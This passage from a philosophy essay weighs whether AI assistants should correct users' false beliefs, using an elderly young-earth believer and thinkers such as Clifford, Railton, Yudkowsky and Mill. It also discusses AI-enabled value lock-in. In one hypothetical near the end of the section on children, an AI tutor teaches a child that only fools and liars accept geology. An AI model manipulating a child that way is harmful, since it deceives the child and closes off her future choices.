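Ruth also has a lot to lose. Her faith makes her husband's death bearable, and people from church drive her to hospital. Neither strictly depends on the age of the Earth. But Ruth learned about the Earth and about heaven from the same people, and if she finds out they were wrong about the Earth, she may start to wonder about heaven. At 81, she would gain almost nothing practical from knowing the Earth's real age, and an assistant that unsettled her couldn't replace the help she gets from church.

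### Why a private belief may matter

The mathematician W. K. Clifford had taken a much harsher view in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which James was answering. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship full of emigrants. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was sound. He especially condemned people who avoid books and company that might make them question what they learned as children, which is roughly what Ruth wants her assistant to help her do.

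Clifford argues that no belief is private, because every belief can affect what people do, and every careless one makes the believer and the people around them more credulous. The debunking experiments support this a little, since people who lost confidence in one conspiracy theory also lost some in others. But they don't show that Ruth makes her neighbours more credulous. Clifford's argument is also about the duties of believers, so even if Ruth has a duty to look at the evidence, it doesn't follow that her assistant may hold her to it.

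Direct harm to other people is a better reason to speak up, and it can depend on how many people share a belief. One person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune (estimates usually range from 12 to 18). Outbreaks die out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which requires:

share of people who are immune > 1 − (1 ÷ 15)

About 93 per cent of a town must be immune to prevent measles outbreaks. If 3 per cent refuses an effective vaccine, the refusals put few other people at risk, but if 10 per cent refuses, babies too young for the vaccine may catch measles. A friend who argues with one parent affects one family, while an assistant that half the town uses could affect whether enough people are immune. The company that trains the assistant therefore has a stronger reason than the friend to make sure parents hear the evidence.

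The truth may also matter to Ruth's own life. Nozick used the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel. They also want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that nobody has manufactured. The surveys suggest that people refuse to plug into the machine partly because they are attached to the life they know, though that is probably not the only reason.

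Nozick's argument is most convincing for truths about the things people build their lives around. If Ruth's husband had secretly despised her, her marriage would have been worse than it felt. The claim that her life has gone badly because she is wrong about rocks is much less plausible. Even if being wrong does make her life worse, that doesn't give anyone else permission to take the belief away from her.

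### What Ruth would want if she understood

People who want to correct Ruth anyway may say that she would thank them if she understood. Philosophers have developed this thought into ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you depends on what a better-informed version of you would want. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) observes that our desires often reflect ignorance or confusion, as we notice in hindsight. He therefore asks us to imagine that a person, A, gains full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons without error about how to get what he wants. Railton calls this improved person A+ and holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

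Railton worded it this way to avoid what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, according to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Making a person fully informed can change what we are asking about. A fully informed Ruth, Ruth+, has no use for a geology book, because she already knows what is in it. If we asked what Ruth+ wanted for herself, we would wrongly conclude that reading the book could do Ruth no good, so we have to ask what Ruth+ wants for Ruth.

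*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) explains that, on this account, natural facts determine what is good for someone, regardless of anyone's opinion. So Ruth could be mistaken about her own good. But people who appeal to Ruth+ tend to assume that she would agree with them. Ruth+ knows that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, but she also knows how frightened Ruth would be if she came to believe it, and who would stop visiting her. She might well want Ruth to have heard about geology at 18 but to be left alone at 81.

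The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Mill similarly argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall in the river.

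Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, or what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where people's wishes, worked out this way, agreed. He also suggested three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction about someone:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person now. Fred would accept box B at once.
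- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Fred's would be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would still be indignant to find box A empty.

Ruth scores badly on all three. She might need years of education before she was glad to know the Earth's age, nobody can predict whether she ever would be, and she may want to know the truth and also keep her belief. She has also already been told that the evidence contradicts her belief, whereas Mill's man doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe.

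Yudkowsky himself warned against using this reasoning on friends. He thought people are too bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He expected different rules to apply to a superintelligence that could examine Fred's brain. Today's assistants can't do that, so their position is much closer to a friend's.

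He also suggested treating predictions about our distant selves more as warnings than as instructions, although he was already revising this rule by the time he finished writing. If our future selves would probably greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, we shouldn't start filling our lives with it, but we should avoid destroying it all. By the same reasoning, a guess that Ruth might one day want the truth gives us good reason to make sure she can still get it, but little reason to press it on her.

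### Different ways of reflecting

There may be no single answer to what Ruth would want after reflection. If she could live for centuries and read everything, she might spend the first century in prayer with her congregation and the second in university libraries, or the other way around. The order shouldn't matter for a factual question, because Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by a number for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. No such rule exists for values. If she prayed first, she might reach the library having decided what she would never give up, but if she read first, she might find prayer hard to take seriously.

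Someone then has to say which of them reflected properly. A philosopher might want Ruth to think calmly and without attachments, but she may regard detachment as a failure to listen to God. If we let her choose the method, she will choose prayer. If we let an idealized Ruth choose, we first have to decide how to idealize her, which was the original question. Ruth's approval of the process afterwards doesn't show that it was a good one. People who join a cult also say that it opened their eyes, so "they would thank you" doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a cult.

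A defender of ideal reflection could hope that all reasonable methods of reflection lead to the same conclusions, but nobody knows whether they do. A more modest reply is that they may lead to the same conclusions on enough questions. The two Ruths might disagree about God, but neither would want to be swindled or left without friends. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies this reply to humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would probably never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should leave toppings alone. If reflection left people as divided about God as they are now, the AI should leave their beliefs about God alone too.

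This objection undermines the claim that every reflective believer would choose the truth over the life they have, because that is a choice between values. It doesn't support the belief that the Earth is young. The Earth's age doesn't depend on what anyone concludes, so a method of reflection that arrives at 6,000 years has gone wrong.

Arbital compares people looking for an acceptable method to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but can agree to let an experiment decide. It notes that such agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows the result. A believer could sincerely promise to accept whatever careful reflection shows while expecting it to support her. The pessimist in the 2025 exchange expects most people to drop such a commitment and switch to a different AI once it threatens a belief central to who they are.

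### A community that need never hear otherwise

In the pessimist's peaceful future, nobody needs a job because governments share the wealth that AI creates, and no central authority decides how far people may use AI to protect their beliefs. The pessimist thought that even then, two changes could together close off some communities for good.

Parents who want to shield their children from the outside world would be right that AI makes it more dangerous. AI systems produce entertainment that is very hard to stop watching, and movements use AI to test new ideas far faster than people could. Con artists now study mainly the very rich because studying a victim takes time, but everyone becomes worth targeting once AI can do that work almost for free.

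At the same time, isolation becomes easy. Today, parents who want to keep out the wider culture have to check every book and find other families who think alike, and their children may struggle to find work later. In the pessimist's future, an AI could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the community's values, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If medicine also ends ageing, the same elders could still be in charge a thousand years later.

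The pessimist imagined a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. It tells him that members will lose their faith unless they deliberately use AI to defend it. When he asks how to do that, it gives him detailed advice on filters, lessons and monitoring. Those who follow the advice keep their faith, and in the year 3000 their homeschooling group still meets every week and teaches that the Earth is young. All this can happen without the AI lying to the pastor or disobeying him.

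Losing even a small share of members each year could nearly empty the group over such a period. Suppose the members don't age and nobody joins. If 1 per cent of those remaining left each year, only about one in 23,000 would remain after a thousand years. If the filters cut that rate to 0.01 per cent, about 90 per cent would remain. The optimist's prediction that people will eventually meet an honest chatbot therefore depends on how close to perfect the filters are.

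In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how AI as capable as people could keep an institution's values fixed. A human teacher might read a geology book and begin to doubt church doctrine. With an AI tutor, the church could store the original version, restart it every term, and have several copies vote on difficult questions. If each of three copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of straying from doctrine, a majority would stray only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Voting wouldn't help if the same geology paper led every copy away from doctrine. The church could keep such papers from the tutor, but then the tutor couldn't learn from them.

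Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such arrangements are feasible, and say little about how likely they are. They expect an institution to last for millions of years if it has overwhelming military and economic power, which a homeschooling group would lack. The immortal elders may also matter less than the pessimist suggests, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues mention, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. An insulated community would survive largely because its neighbours let it, so the neighbours would have to decide whether they should.

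### Freedom to insulate and freedom to ask

The pessimist disliked this future but called the obvious remedy illiberal. It would mean banning assistants that protect their users' beliefs, or requiring every assistant to lead people through an approved kind of reflection. The pessimist also doubted that AI companies should decide how much of the outside world their customers have to face.

This worry is stronger because it is hard to choose a method of reflection. If prayer and detached study lead to different conclusions about God, a government that requires detached study has in effect taken a side on religion. Teaching everyone the age of the Earth is less objectionable because the answer doesn't depend on the method. Even so, a law that made Ruth sit through the lesson at 81 would be hard to defend.

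The optimist doubted that a society which had handled AI this well would let anyone keep others away from honest assistants. The pessimist answered that Americans already let parents homeschool their children. The optimist accepted this, but didn't expect isolation to become so common or to divide society so deeply.

For adults like Ruth, the two positions are compatible. She can be free to use an assistant that never mentions geology and free to open a different one whenever she likes. The positions conflict when one person controls another's assistant. The pessimist has a strong case for screening strange chatbots, since many of them will be predatory. But a screening assistant could judge them by their methods, blocking those that lie or exploit loneliness and letting through those that state their purpose and give sources. Ruth could still refuse to talk to any chatbot it let through.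 If a pastor sets up everyone's screening to block honest geologists along with swindlers, protection from fraud no longer justifies the screening.

### Children

Ruth has at least chosen to stay in her church. Most of the case for leaving her alone doesn't apply to a child in the community, who has made no such choice. Mill limited his principle to adults, and Yudkowsky made parents and children an exception to his rule about friends. James defended people who find both answers believable, and a child who has met only one answer isn't choosing between them. Asking what the child would want on reflection doesn't help much, because the upbringing in dispute will shape the adult who reflects.

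Parents have a strong claim to shape their children's beliefs, because they have to teach a child something before the child can judge it, and they usually care about the child more than a company or a government does. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so adults should keep some choices available until a child is old enough to make them. That right can't require parents to be neutral, because every upbringing makes some lives easier to choose than others. But it does count against an upbringing designed so that the child never learns there is a choice.

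The pessimist's comparison with homeschooling overlooks that, until now, homeschooled children have usually grown up, left home and met people who think differently, whatever their parents wanted. A society that allows homeschooling has been able to rely on this. If AI removes those encounters, the same permission would allow a much more complete isolation from other views, and accepting homeschooling today doesn't mean accepting that.

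In *On Liberty*, Mill suggested a compromise in which the state would examine every child, but only on facts. On religion and other disputed subjects, examiners would ask what various people believe and on what grounds, not who is right. The age of the Earth has a well-supported answer, but examiners could treat it the same way to avoid a fight with families. A ten-year-old in the pessimist's community could then pass by explaining how geologists date rocks, and could add that her church disagrees. Her parents could go on teaching their religion, and she would know that the question exists. But an AI tutor could prepare her perfectly for the exam while convincing her that only fools and liars accept the geologists' answer.

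### Three middle positions

An assistant could answer truthfully when asked and otherwise leave people's beliefs alone. This suits Ruth. If she asks how old the Earth is, the assistant gives her the real figure, and otherwise it doesn't raise the subject. But many people would keep false beliefs that a more forward assistant could have corrected. This approach also wouldn't help people who don't know there is anything to ask, such as a man who takes a herbal remedy without realising that it interferes with his heart medicine, or people endangered by someone else's belief, like Ben's son. An assistant could instead mention serious dangers once, unasked, and leave harmless errors alone.

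People could also set limits that they can later undo. Ruth could tell her assistant never to bring up geology, and change the setting whenever she wanted. Mill thought nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A limit that Ruth could never lift would raise a similar objection. But some people would lose something if every limit could be undone, since a monk, for example, may value a vow because it is permanent.

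One neutral reminder of the limit each year seems tolerable. If the assistant never mentions it again, a choice Ruth made in the month her husband died could last the rest of her life, but asking every week whether she has reconsidered is pressing her to change it. A day's delay before a change takes effect would help someone who set the limit because she reads frightening things at three in the morning. Neither the reminder nor the delay helps a woman whose husband chose her settings and knows her password.

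She needs a guaranteed way out. In the same book as the experience machine, Nozick imagined a society made up of many communities, each as strict as its members liked, which anyone could leave. He saw that children were a problem for this, since someone has to make sure they know about the alternatives. With AI, a way out would have to include a private conversation with an honest assistant that the community doesn't control. It would also have to include money and somewhere to live, because permission to leave is little use to someone who has neither.

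Such a guarantee requires much less than mandated reflection, since it gives people someone to ask without making them listen. But the community has to accept a line of communication it can't monitor, which swindlers will also try to use, and someone from outside has to check that the line works. Even with the guarantee, leaving will be painful for a person whose whole family stays behind.

The guarantee most badly fails people who never think of using it. A woman who grew up learning that all outsiders are predators has no reason to try the private line at 18, and her community can truthfully say that nobody stopped her. To help her, the guarantee would have to start in childhood, with something like Mill's examination and a few conversations with outsiders. Her parents would probably see those conversations as an intrusion, and they would be partly right.
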